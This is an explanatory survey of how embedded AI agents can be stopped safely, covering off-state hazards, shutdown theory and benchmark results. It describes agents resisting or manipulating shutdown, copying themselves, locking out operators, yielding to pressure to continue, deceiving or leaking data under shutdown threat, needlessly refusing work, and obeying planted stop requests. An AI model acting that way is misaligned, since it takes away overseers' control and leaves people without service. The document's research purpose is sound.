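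| Place | What a halt there stops | What survives | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Instructions the model has already issued | Model provider |
| The connections to tools and services | Use of a particular tool | The agent's program, which may retry or find another route | Deployer |
| The server that runs the agent's program | That copy of the program | The model, and the possibility of starting the program elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
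| The servers that run the model | Answers to new requests | The program, with tool calls it has already issued | Model provider |
| The processors | Computing on them | Chips already in use, because export controls cover acquiring them and not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | The local equipment | Everything the agent has already done elsewhere | Utility or data center |

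None of these halts reverses what the agent has already done in other systems, a gap that Perez calls the "blind spot of stop". The list of six places is also incomplete. The OpenAI agents that broke out in July 2026 had been communicating through a shared store of software components, which gave their operators a seventh place to intervene.

Halting an agent in several places at once closes some of the gaps. If the deployer shuts down the program and every outside service cancels the agent's credentials, a copy that starts elsewhere cannot use those services. But this requires companies to cooperate, and Perez finds that no law in force obliges the firms that share a deployment to work together to stop it.

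Cutting the power stops the local equipment whatever the software is doing, but it may also destroy or corrupt the agent's logs, making it harder to work out what the agent did. At the water utility, the log would have been the quickest way to find out which valves the agent had closed. An operator who expects to clean up afterwards would do better to revoke the agent's credentials and keep the logs, unless the agent is doing serious harm every second.

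### Escalators, chemical plants, railways and agents

Other industries also have machines that are not always safe to stop. Perez compares four kinds of stop, and the escalator's is the simplest. Anyone can see the danger and press the button, and people can use a stopped escalator as stairs. An abrupt stop can still throw riders off balance, so Washington's transit authority used a gradual "glide stop" for ordinary halts. The bigger problem is getting someone to press the button. At a station near Boston in February 2026, riders walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and he later died. An escalator has a good safe state, but unlike a weak link, it depends on someone to act.

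The steps for shutting down a chemical plant must happen in the right order, and a separate safety system carries them out. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that was built to reprogram the plant's safety system. They found it only because it accidentally made the safety controllers fail, which triggered their safe default of shutting the plant down.

Some agent software also controls when a stop takes effect. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, lets an agent stop only at checkpoints between actions, because killing it in the middle of one can leave shared data half changed. But an agent that gets stuck before reaching a checkpoint won't stop, so the operator also needs a cruder way to stop it. A checkpoint also protects only the current action. If the trading agent stopped at a checkpoint between buying the oil and selling the futures,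 the firm would still be exposed to a fall in the oil price.

On a railway, a stationary train is a hazard to the one behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the guard of a stopped train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay detonators on the rails, small explosive charges that went off under the wheels of an approaching train. A driver who heard one had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

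Passenger alarms developed differently. On current carriages, an alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform, where stopping is safe because people can get off. A trading agent could similarly finish protecting the firm's position before it stops, as long as the fault has not made its trades untrustworthy.

Perez puts agentic AI in its own class because stopping it may require steps in the right order and coordination between several companies, and because a capable system may resist being stopped. He acknowledges that real cases can mix features of several classes, and many agents fit the older classes quite well. The coding agent is close to an escalator. The grid agent is more like a chemical plant, which operators would not switch off without a procedure. The possibility of resistance is new with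 agents, and it matters more as they become more capable.

### How a safe state can disappear

Detonators stopped being practical as trains became faster, because a faster train needs more room to stop and the guard had to walk farther to lay the charges. Crews now warn the signaller by radio or telephone, or clip a wire across the rails so that the signalling system registers the line as occupied. This is quicker and safer, but it relies on equipment that the guard did not need when using detonators.

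Something similar can happen when an agent takes over a job. At first, the people who used to do it are still there and can step in, so the agent is safe to switch off. Later they retire or move to other work, and their replacements may never have done the job by hand. The firm may also cancel the old software or sell the spare equipment to stop paying for things it doesn't use.

Stopping an AI agent can become unsafe even if the agent and the system it runs stay the same, because the staff may become slower to take over. Suppose an agent running a power grid stops on a winter morning, when demand is 30,000 megawatts and rising by 100 megawatts a minute. The generators hold their last settings and can automatically release another 1,500 megawatts, which covers the increase for 15 minutes. If the control-room staff can take over in 10 minutes, nobody loses power. Ten years later, the staff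 have only ever watched the agent work, and they need 40 minutes to take over. If the agent stops under the same conditions, demand rises by 4,000 megawatts in that time, and the grid has to disconnect customers who use 2,500 megawatts, about 7% of the total.

Shu and Wei's model gives a theoretical reason to expect this kind of dependence. In the model, organizations send each task to whichever person or system does it best for the money. The more tasks a system does, the better the surrounding work fits it, so it attracts still more. The model assumes this feedback and gives no evidence of how strong it is in real organizations. Still, the pressure it describes is familiar, because maintaining a backup costs money every year and may bring no visible benefit for a decade.

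Regulation does little to counter that pressure. Perez notes that US emergency planning rules for health care, banks and the power grid don't require organizations to be able to provide the service without AI. Organizations can keep that ability voluntarily, for example by running the service by hand for one day every few months. Such a drill would also be a form of positive verification, since it would show whether the agent can still be switched off without causing harm.

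Nuclear weapons lost a safe state in a similar way when designers sealed the core inside the weapon. Weapon engineers eventually looked for a replacement, but a firm that has lost its manual skills may not realize it needs one.

### Arsenals that act when communications fail

The nuclear comparison is also less reassuring for a whole arsenal. A single warhead that receives no signal does nothing, but if an arsenal meant to deter an attack did the same, an enemy could escape retaliation by destroying the leadership first. Strategists call a system "fail-deadly" if it ensures a violent response even when an attack has killed the people who would order it.

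The best-known example is the Soviet system Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. According to Valery Yarynich, who helped develop it, the system lay mostly dormant until a high official switched it on in a crisis. It then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If they did, and no further signs of attack appeared for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shut itself down. If the links were dead, it gave launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

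Former Soviet officials disagree about how automatic Perimeter was, and a few have said that the leadership rejected the idea. In more recent accounts, people generally make the final decision. Even in those accounts, lost communications brought a launch closer, because they were part of the evidence that the country's leaders were dead. On the Metropolitan Railway, by contrast, silence meant that a driver had to stop.

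In Britain, each prime minister writes "letters of last resort" to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, who open them if an attack appears to have destroyed the government. The contents are secret, and a prime minister may well order the commander not to fire. A crew that loses contact with the government therefore falls back on the prime minister's earlier decision, which may or may not be safe.

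Some argue that fail-deadly systems make war less likely. Yarynich said that Soviet leaders could switch on Perimeter and wait instead of launching on an uncertain warning, knowing that retaliation no longer depended on their survival. This is plausible, but it works only if the system never mistakes an accident and a broken communications line for an attack. Nobody has tested that in a real crisis.

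Weak links therefore solve a narrower problem than the one nuclear arsenals pose, and do not affect what an intact arsenal does when its commanders stop communicating. Similarly, switching off one AI agent may not stop the service it belongs to. Companies that cannot tolerate interruptions often run several copies of a program and start another when one fails. Each copy may be inert once it is off, but stopping it starts a replacement, so an operator also has to disable the replacement mechanism.

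### Extending "assured safety" to reactors, dams and grids

Donnell extends his idea of "assured safety" beyond weapons to nuclear reactors, hydroelectric dams and electrical grids. In this general sense, it means a system is safe in any accident, including one its designers did not foresee. He specifies what the safe condition would be only for the weapon.

Many nuclear reactors are only partly safe when they lose power. Their control rods drop into the core under their own weight, which stops the chain reaction without anyone's help. But the fuel still gives off heat, at first about 6% or 7% of the reactor's full power, and it can melt unless something carries the heat away. This happened at Fukushima in 2011, after the reactors had shut down. Some newer designs therefore add a second passive safeguard, which cools the fuel for days by natural circulation, without pumps.

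A dam with an empty reservoir is inert, but emptying it can take weeks, and releasing the water too quickly would itself cause a flood. Engineers can instead build a spillway without gates, so excess water flows over it automatically. This protects against one danger, an overfull reservoir, while the dam keeps working.

Grids are the hardest of the three. Sandia's workplace guide lists loss of "mission capability" among the consequences that managers must try to prevent. A grid's mission is to supply electricity, so even a safe shutdown that leaves every power line intact fails the people who depend on it.

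Another definition of assured safety, also from Sandia National Laboratories, calls for designs that need the fewest assumptions about the accident. Weapon designers need few assumptions because the same state is safe in a fire, a crash or a flood. On a power grid, the right response depends on what has gone wrong. Operators should disconnect a line that is starting a wildfire, but disconnecting the same line during a cold spell could leave people without heating. The same is true of embedded AI agents. The trading agent should stop at once if it is selling everything by mistake, but if its only fault is a garbled log entry, it should finish protecting the firm before stopping.

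This rules out copying the weak link, but two of the weapon's other principles, isolation and incompatibility, do not depend on an inert state and are useful even in equipment that has to keep running. *Predictable Safety in the Control of High Consequence Systems* (Covan, 1998) applied both, along with inoperability, to the controls of a gas furnace. A furnace can usually be inoperable safely, since a house can go without heating for a few hours.

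At Sandia, for example, a worker connected a container of sulfuric acid to a system for dispensing sodium hydroxide, and the two chemicals reacted in the pipes. Nobody was hurt. Sandia then began trying out couplings that make it physically impossible to connect an acid container to a line meant for a base. The couplings prevent that mistake without shutting down the dispensing system or changing how it works.

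For an AI agent, isolation could mean withholding the credentials for actions it never needs to take. Incompatibility could mean that a dangerous action requires a code the agent does not have. The comparison with weapons is weaker here, because stray current cannot search for the pattern that opens a strong link, while a capable agent might find the code in somebody's email or persuade a tired employee to enter it.

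Sandia's guide also distinguishes engineered controls, which physically prevent an error or reveal it in time, from administrative ones, such as rules and inspections. It concludes that no number of administrative controls can assure nuclear safety, because people eventually make mistakes. It adds that having a second person check the work helps much less than most people expect.

Many of the safeguards on AI agents look administrative by this standard. As Perez puts it, an instruction not to exceed a limit is only another consideration that the model weighs, and a person who approves hundreds of actions a day will let some bad ones through. In contrast, if a generator's own controller blocks any sudden change in output, that is an engineered control. It limits what a faulty grid agent can do while it is running, and it still works after someone switches the agent off.

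## What theories of AI shutdown assume about the off state

Theories of AI shutdown mostly address whether an agent will accept being stopped. This is a separate problem from whether the people and systems around the agent can cope when it stops, and solving one does not solve the other.

| | People can do without the agent | People cannot do without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent accepts a stop** | A coding agent halts in its sandbox, and its work is late | A grid agent halts on command, and a city may lose power |
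| **The agent resists a stop** | A coding agent copies itself to another server, although stopping it would have harmed nobody | A grid agent locks out its operators, who would risk a blackout even if they regained control |

Training an agent to accept stops moves a case only from the bottom row to the top. Backup staff and equipment can move it from right to left, but they don't keep an agent from resisting. The theories still bear on both questions because each assumes something about the off state, meaning the condition, after a stop, of the agent and everything it was running.

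### Balancing the reward for shutting down

Much of the later work builds on *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). The paper calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it, and studies shutdown as a crude form of correction. Its agent maximizes expected utility, which is the agent's average score over the outcomes it considers possible. The agent acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. It should shut down if they press the button and otherwise pursue its normal goal. It should also have no reason to prevent or cause the press, and any new software it builds should obey shutdown commands too.

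A simple design scores the agent on its work if nobody presses the shutdown button and gives it a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will give up some of its work score to prevent the press if this reward is too low, or to cause it if the reward is too high. Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 points and the programmers press the button half the time. By doing slightly worse work, worth 9 points, the agent can lower the chance of a press to 10% or raise it to 90%.

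| Reward for shutting down | Expected score if it leaves the button alone | If it makes a press unlikely | If it makes a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | **8.5** | 4.5 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9.7 | **15.3** |

The agent leaves the button alone only when the reward for shutting down is close to what it expects from carrying on, and that expectation changes as it works. Soares and colleagues therefore examine "utility indifference", a technique proposed by Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the paper. It adjusts the reward so that the agent always expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. They prove that such an agent shuts down when told to and will not give up any of its normal score just to change the chance of a press.

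The technique has odd side effects. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, which is worth 10, so the adjustment raises the reward for being shut down to 10 as well. The agent builds the arm because it then expects 10 however the coin lands, rather than an average of 5.

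Another flaw affects the off state directly. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button. But the adjustment that makes the agent accept shutdown also compensates it for any loss from a bad one, so it has no reason to prepare for a safe halt and will not accept even a slight delay to its normal work to do so.

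All of this assumes that the programmers can already describe a good shutdown. Soares and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic in a footnote, and write that "adequately defining safe shutdown behavior is a difficult problem in its own right." If the agent is halfway through constructing a building, immediately giving up control of the machinery could endanger people nearby. Taking down what it has built could require parts of the agent to keep running for days. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a reference page on the technique, also assumes a satisfactory description of shutdown so that it can focus on how to make an agent switch to it.

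### Why useful agents care about the button

Thornley (2024) proves three theorems that cover a wider class of agents in *The shutdown problem*. One applies when an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the probability of a press. If the agent prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, it will try to prevent the press, and if it prefers the opposite, it will try to cause it. The theorem's fairly mild conditions include thinking at least one step ahead, having consistent preferences, and having no objection to manipulating the button as such.

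An agent could escape this result by not caring whether anyone presses the button, but another of the theorems makes that difficult for a useful agent. In Thornley's example, an agent prefers discovering more facts to fewer when comparing lives of the same length. It can discover zero to five facts in either a short life, which ends in an early shutdown, or a long one. That gives 36 pairs of a short life and a long one. If the agent is indifferent between three facts in a short life and two in a long one, it must prefer three facts in a long life to three in a short one. By the same reasoning, it can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs. In the other pairs, of which there are at least 30, it has a reason to influence the button.

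Thornley's remaining theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to control the shutdown button. Agents need patience to plan ahead. A useful agent, for example, should prefer discovering 101 facts in the next period to discovering 50 in this one. But such an agent would also give up the 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101.

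These theorems show which properties lead to resistance, but they don't prove that real agents will resist. Thornley uses them to look for a property that designers could remove. One candidate is completeness, the requirement that an agent can compare any two outcomes. An agent without it might have no preference between a short life and a long one, even after a slight improvement to one of them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) challenges an older argument for expecting resistance, that survival helps with almost any goal. An agent may have several goals, and survival can serve one while harming another, so the argument needs further assumptions about what the goals are and how much each matters. That is a good reason to doubt that resistance is inevitable, but some models have resisted shutdown in tests.

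In Thornley's model, the agent's history ends as soon as someone presses the button. One condition of the patience theorem requires the agent to be indifferent between any two histories with the same score in every period and the same moment of shutdown. At the water utility in the opening example, one history might end with the valves open and another with them closed. If the difference had not yet affected the agent's score, the agent would have no preference between them. Ending the history at shutdown is a reasonable simplification for studying manipulation of the button, but it leaves the off state out of the theory.

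### Agents that learn to ignore interruptions

Agents can also learn to avoid being shut down because earlier shutdowns reduced their reward. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot may learn to stay indoors even though its designers wanted it to go out.

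Orseau and Armstrong have an interruption temporarily replace the agent's behavior, and they use a learning method that the replacement does not bias. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, rates each action by the best thing the agent could do next. Sarsa, a close relative, rates it by what the agent actually does next, so a forced stop lowers the rating of the actions that led to it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. A safely interruptible agent eventually behaves as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

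The proof requires some interruptions to fail, which an operator might not expect. The failures are necessary because an agent that people always interrupt in the same place never learns what lies beyond that place. On one schedule that satisfies the proof, with its constant at the largest permitted value, pressing the button would work about 86% of the time after 1,000 steps and 93% after a million. A smaller constant makes the button more reliable but slows the agent's exploration.

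The designers must also supply the behavior that replaces the agent's own, such as stepping back from a cliff or stopping all movement. The definition of safe interruptibility doesn't restrict this behavior, so an agent could meet the definition even if every interruption sent it over the cliff. The Q-learning result assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other, which rules out permanent damage. Both assumptions are acceptable in a theory of learning, but together they leave out most of what makes an off state safe or unsafe.

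An agent that ignores future stops can also make them more dangerous. Suppose the water agent can save $100 by closing the old route before it opens the new one. There is a 2% chance that an operator will stop it in between, and the resulting loss of pressure would cost the town $50,000. The cheaper order thus has an expected cost of $1,000, ten times what it saves. An agent that plans as if nobody will interrupt it chooses the cheaper order anyway, and so does an agent with utility indifference. An agent that took the risk into account would open the new route first. But it would also have an incentive to disable the stop, because it could then save the $100 without the risk.

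### The off-switch game with a cost of stopping

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, look for an agent that has a positive reason to keep its off switch. Their robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is unsure what they are. It can take an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off. If the human chooses well, the robot can infer from being switched off that the action would have been harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that proposing the action is then never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either helpful or harmful.

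Theories of AI shutdown assign the off state a utility of zero, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) does. This is mathematically harmless, because any outcome can serve as the zero point of a scale. But readers can easily overlook how much depends on what the off state is like.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the robot defers, the human will allow the good action and stop the bad one. If being off is worth 0, deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, which is 6 more than the robot's best alternative, switching itself off.

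If being off has a value of −15, the human still stops the bad action, because −15 is better than −20. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0, only 2 more than acting without asking. If being off has a value of −25, a sensible human allows even the bad action, so the human's knowledge no longer changes what happens and the agent gains nothing by deferring.

| Cost of being off | Value of deferring | Value of acting without asking | Value of switching itself off | Advantage of deferring | Human error rate that would cancel the advantage |
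|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 43% |
| 2 | 5.2 | −2 | −2 | 7.2 | 50% |
| 15 | 0 | −2 | −15 | 2 | 12% |
| 25 | −2 | −2 | −25 | 0 | Any errors at all |

The advantage of oversight rises until the loss from shutdown reaches 2, because the robot's option of switching itself off becomes less attractive and the human's judgment becomes more valuable. Beyond that, each extra point of loss reduces the advantage by 0.4, because the human incurs it in the 40% of cases where the action is bad. The advantage reaches zero at a loss of 20.

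The last column of the table is for a human who picks the wrong option with a fixed probability. If being off causes no loss, the robot does better by deferring unless the human is wrong at least 43% of the time. If being off causes a loss of 15, an error rate of 12% is enough to make a robot that cares only about the human's interests bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model error differently but reach a similar conclusion about people with poor judgment. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and they write that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

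A human who misjudges the harm of stopping creates the same problem. If being off really has a value of −25 but the human believes it is harmless, the human will stop the bad action, and deferring will be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 25 = −4, which is worse than the −2 from acting without asking. This could easily happen with an embedded agent, whose operators may have forgotten how many other systems depend on it. A harmful off state can therefore lead a well-meaning agent to resist shutdown, which links the two questions that the table at the start of this section separates.

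*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises a different objection, which applies even if being off does no harm. The robot defers because it treats the human's choice as information about what is valuable. If the programmers made a mistake in the set of goals the robot considers possible, the robot may learn nothing it regards as relevant from a shutdown command and can lose its incentive to obey. This weakness is serious because programmers' mistakes are one of the main reasons to have an off switch.

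### Giving the stop command absolute priority

One response is to prevent the agent from weighing the stop command against anything else. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) explains why a large reward for obeying is not enough. Suppose an agent gets 100 points for obeying a stop command and up to 30 for each task it completes. Ignoring the command earns more points if the agent can use the extra time to finish four tasks worth 30 each. A bigger reward for obeying only raises the number of tasks needed, and there is no limit to how many the agent could complete.

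An infinite reward fails for a different reason. The agent could no longer tell a good task from a bad one, because infinity plus 5 is no larger than infinity plus 3. Benavoli and colleagues instead rank outcomes the way a dictionary orders words. The agent first compares outcomes by whether they follow the shutdown instruction, and considers its tasks only to break a tie. No number of completed tasks can then outweigh one act of disobedience, but the agent can still choose between tasks. What counts as obedience also has to change with the instruction, so that shutting down is disobedient if people have told the agent to carry on.

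Benavoli and colleagues require the preference about shutdown to be independent of the task, as it would be for an emergency stop equally appropriate whatever the machine is doing. This fits a coding agent in a sandbox, but not a trading agent that has bought oil and not yet hedged against a fall in the price.

They treat the consequences of stopping as a separate question. When an aircraft's autopilot shuts down, a qualified pilot takes over, and if no human operator is available, the system can enter a fail-safe state. They argue that obedience is acceptable provided that "the surrounding infrastructure can handle the resulting transition to a safe state". Of the shutdown theories discussed here, theirs states this condition most explicitly. But they describe it as all that designers need to ensure, which makes it sound easier than it is. An airline has to keep trained pilots in the cockpit,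 and a company whose staff have forgotten how to do an agent's job has nobody who can take over.

Absolute priority also causes problems when the agent cannot be sure that the stop mechanism works. Even a tiny improvement in the mechanism's reliability then outranks any amount of useful work, so the agent could spend all its time checking it. Soares and colleagues anticipated this problem when they warned against requiring an agent to preserve its shutdown behavior "at all costs". Benavoli and colleagues avoid it by letting the agent decide directly whether the shutdown happens, and they leave how to build such preferences into a real system to future work.

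In the reworked off-switch game, an agent with these preferences would obey a mistaken stop that causes a loss of 25, even though the bad action would cause a loss of only 20. There is still a good case for obedience, because the agent's estimate of the loss may be wrong, and an agent that may refuse any stop it thinks would cause too great a loss can find a reason to refuse almost all of them. But if the agent obeys, people alone are responsible for providing a safe state, and they must do so before they press the button.

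### Agents that shut themselves down

The proposals closest to a weak link give the agent the goal of being shut down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) suggests giving an AI system shutdown as its only final goal and putting obstacles in the way. Its developers offer it access to a shutdown button in return for useful work. If they fear that it will learn to hack, for example, they can lock the button in a safe that opens only with a cryptographic code. If the system learns to break codes, it opens the safe and shuts down instead of using its new ability on anyone else.

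*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the idea with two nested sandboxes. The outer one is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak so that an AI with any worrying ability can get out of it and reach a shutdown button. For instance, an AI that gained unrestricted internet access could shut itself down by visiting a particular website. Solving a set of puzzles about other people's beliefs could also open the inner sandbox, because an AI that understands people well enough to do so may soon be able to manipulate them.

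This is very like the race between a weak link and a strong link. The inner sandbox has to give way before the outer one, and the growing danger itself causes the shutdown. Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers following this method would never create a dangerous AI, but it depends on four assumptions:

- Every dangerous combination of abilities includes a lesser one that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
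- Developers test a system at that intermediate level before they build a dangerous one.
- A system that can escape presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

Weapon engineers can justify the corresponding assumptions much more easily, because the capacitor melts at a lower temperature than the one at which the switches fail. An AI system's abilities do not lie on a single scale like temperature, so it might become dangerous in a way that nobody had built an exit for. A new model could also be so much more capable than the last that it skips the intermediate level. A melted capacitor stays melted, but developers can restart an AI system with a stronger inner sandbox, and Conitzer worries that competition would push them to do this repeatedly.

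Conitzer also warns that the system might spend years unable to reach the button while people come to rely on it, perhaps for their survival, and then find a way to shut itself down. Going back to an earlier model may not help, because if a newly published discovery let the system reach the button, earlier models might be able to use it too. He suggests puzzles that a system either solves at once or never solves, which would make a late shutdown less likely. Even so, operators have no say over when such an agent shuts itself down. It could stop running a power grid on a winter morning, when they might have chosen to wait.

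Goldstein and Robinson write that "shutdown is a safe goal" because an AI system that has shut down stops acting. Pending effects and uncontrolled processes call this assumption into question. But they do recognize that a system expecting to be switched on again might set up cyber defenses before a temporary shutdown, to stop people from permanently disabling it while it is off. Those defenses would remain active in the off state.

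Soares and colleagues had already pointed out another danger: an agent that wants to be shut down might do harm on purpose so that people press the button. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it looks, in part because people who notice a threat can end it by letting the system shut down, and they lose little by doing so. That is convincing for a chatbot or a coding agent, but much less so for an agent that runs a power grid, because shutting it down could cause a blackout.

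Both proposals also depend on training the goal correctly. An agent might come to value pressing the button instead of being shut down, and so disable the mechanism behind the button to keep pressing it. It might try to be shut down as many times as possible. Goldstein and Robinson also consider an agent that regards all its copies as itself and concludes that it has to destroy them too. A weak link, such as a capacitor that melts, carries none of these risks because it has no goal.

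### Doing nothing as a baseline, and plans that can stop halfway

Theories of AI shutdown don't describe the safe state, but research on the side effects of AI has begun to. Conitzer recommends combining his safety valve with this research, so that an AI system capable of reaching the button would press it and change nothing else. One method he cites, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, compares each action with doing nothing and penalizes the agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein instead compare the world with one in which nobody switched the agent on.

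Comparing an agent with inaction works best where doing nothing is harmless. A driver who does nothing on a winding road goes into a ditch. Suppose a grid agent loses one point for every home whose electricity supply differs from what it would have been without the agent. If a million homes would have lost power and the agent keeps their power on, it loses a million points, the same penalty it would get for cutting off a million homes that would have had power. Designers could compare the agent with a competent human operator instead, but they would have to specify what a competent operator does, which is about as hard as specifying a safe shutdown.

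Other research tries to keep an agent's actions reversible. Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues train an agent both to do a task and to return to its starting point. If the agent estimates that its next action would make the return impossible, it aborts the attempt. This helps it avoid mistakes it cannot undo, but it has to keep running to return, so if an operator cuts its power halfway, it stays where it is.

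A plan is safe to cut off at any moment only if every intermediate state is acceptable by itself, which is a stricter requirement. Whether a plan meets it can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose the town in the opening example needs 25 units of water, each of the two old valves carries 15, and each of the three new pumping stations supplies 10.

| Order of work | Supply after each step | Steps after which a stop leaves the town short |
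|---|---|---|
| Close the valves, then start the stations | 15, 0, 10, 20, 30 | 4 of 5 |
| Start the stations, then close the valves | 40, 50, 60, 45, 30 | None |

If both routes can run at once, the designers can therefore require that supply never falls below 25 after any step. The agent then chooses the safer order without predicting whether anyone will stop it, and it would save no money by disabling the stop. At least for this job, the agent can prepare for a stop without having a reason to prevent it.

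Not every job has such an order. Whether the trading agent first buys the oil or first sells the futures, the firm is exposed to price changes in between. The agent can reduce the exposure by splitting the $10 million trade into ten parts and hedging each one before buying the next. A stop would then leave at most $1 million of oil unhedged, and a 5% fall in the price would cost $50,000 instead of $500,000. Grid balancing never finishes, so no order of steps makes it safe for the agent to stop unless something else takes over.

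## Tests of interrupting AI agents and undoing their actions

Researchers have begun to interrupt AI agents mid-task to see whether they stop. ForesightSafety-SAGE, the collection by Jia and colleagues that includes the permit agent described earlier, contains 67 interruption scenarios. In each one, an agent runs a job such as dispensing medication, moving goods around a warehouse or irrigating fields. Somebody tells it to stop, pause or wait for a review while at least one operation is still queued.

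To pass, the agent must make no further changes, hold or cancel the queued operations, save a checkpoint of the job's progress, and wait for explicit clearance to resume. It fails if it acknowledges the pause but runs the next operation anyway. A second model plays an impatient user who argues that the job is almost finished or that the agent should clear the queue first, but who may not claim that anyone has lifted the stop.

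Jia and colleagues ran 12 models through every scenario twice, once telling the agent that people trusted it to work independently and once warning it about the risks of its own actions. One of the AI judges that scored the runs found that agents failed to stop properly in 12.3% of them. Most of those failures came from Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in 2024 and which failed in 91% of its runs. Without it, the average is about 5%. Doubao-Seed-1.6 failed in 25% of its runs, and the other ten models each failed in less than 10%, including three that never failed. The agents also did better on interruptions than on most other situations in the collection. Across all situations, the main judge rated 47.1% of runs unsafe.

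In the four interruption failures that Jia and colleagues examined closely, the agent resisted the user's pressure for the first two exchanges, then gave in on the third or fourth. They suggest a latch that disables the tools the agent would need to continue as soon as somebody interrupts it. This would be an engineered control in Sandia's sense, because it would work no matter how persuasive the user was.

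Some agents also stop unnecessarily. Claude Haiku 4.5 never failed an interruption scenario, but in a sample covering every type of scenario, it refused or stopped in 26% of runs even though it had a safe way to continue. Such behavior could do a lot of harm in a hospital pharmacy, though it does little in a sandbox.

### When shutdown is a threat

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, studied what agents do when they have a motive to misbehave. Their benchmark, IMPRESS, places agents in ordinary workplaces where nobody asks for anything harmful and a harmless solution is always available. In some scenarios, the agent faces shutdown or new restrictions. The 21 agents tested took a risky action, such as deceiving somebody or leaking private data, in 15.8% of these cases.

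This figure for the shutdown-threat scenarios counts risky actions of any kind, so it is not the rate at which agents refuse to stop. It is also lower than the 20.9% for all scenarios and the 26.0% for scenarios that tempted the agent to take a shortcut. In experiments where a shutdown would keep the agent from finishing its task, a few models have resisted at much higher rates, although *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the other models' results in a leading study may be evidence against widespread resistance.

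Someone also has to notice that an agent needs stopping. Chen and colleagues used a safety filter, Llama Guard 4, to check the records of 400 runs, 80 of which their AI judge had rated risky. The filter flagged six runs as unsafe, only one of which was among the 80. An operator relying on that filter would rarely have known to intervene, though a monitor built for this job might do much better.

### Genuine and false stop commands

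An agent should always obey a stop command from its operator and never obey one from a stranger. This resembles the always/never requirement for nuclear weapons and creates a similar conflict, because an agent that obeys stop commands more readily is also easier for a stranger to sabotage.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested both interrupting agents and undoing their actions. They inserted a stop request at a random point in records of agents doing software tasks and observed how a model responded. They ran 63,000 tests, covering seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six wordings of the request and ten positions. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. They failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one set of tasks, 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers, and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks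 that agents carry out by typing commands.

Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature, and planted false stop requests in files and database results that the agent had to read. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to obey a genuine stop, with signature check | Failed to obey a genuine stop, without signature check | Obeyed a planted stop |
|---|---|---|---|
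| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, the models that obeyed genuine stops most reliably were also the easiest to fool. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored only 4% of genuine stops but obeyed 26 of the 32 planted ones. The comparison is a little unfair because every planted request claimed that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt, the wording that models obeyed most often in genuine requests. Adding a signature reduced Fable 5's failures from 23% to zero, which suggests that many of the apparent refusals came from doubt about who was asking.

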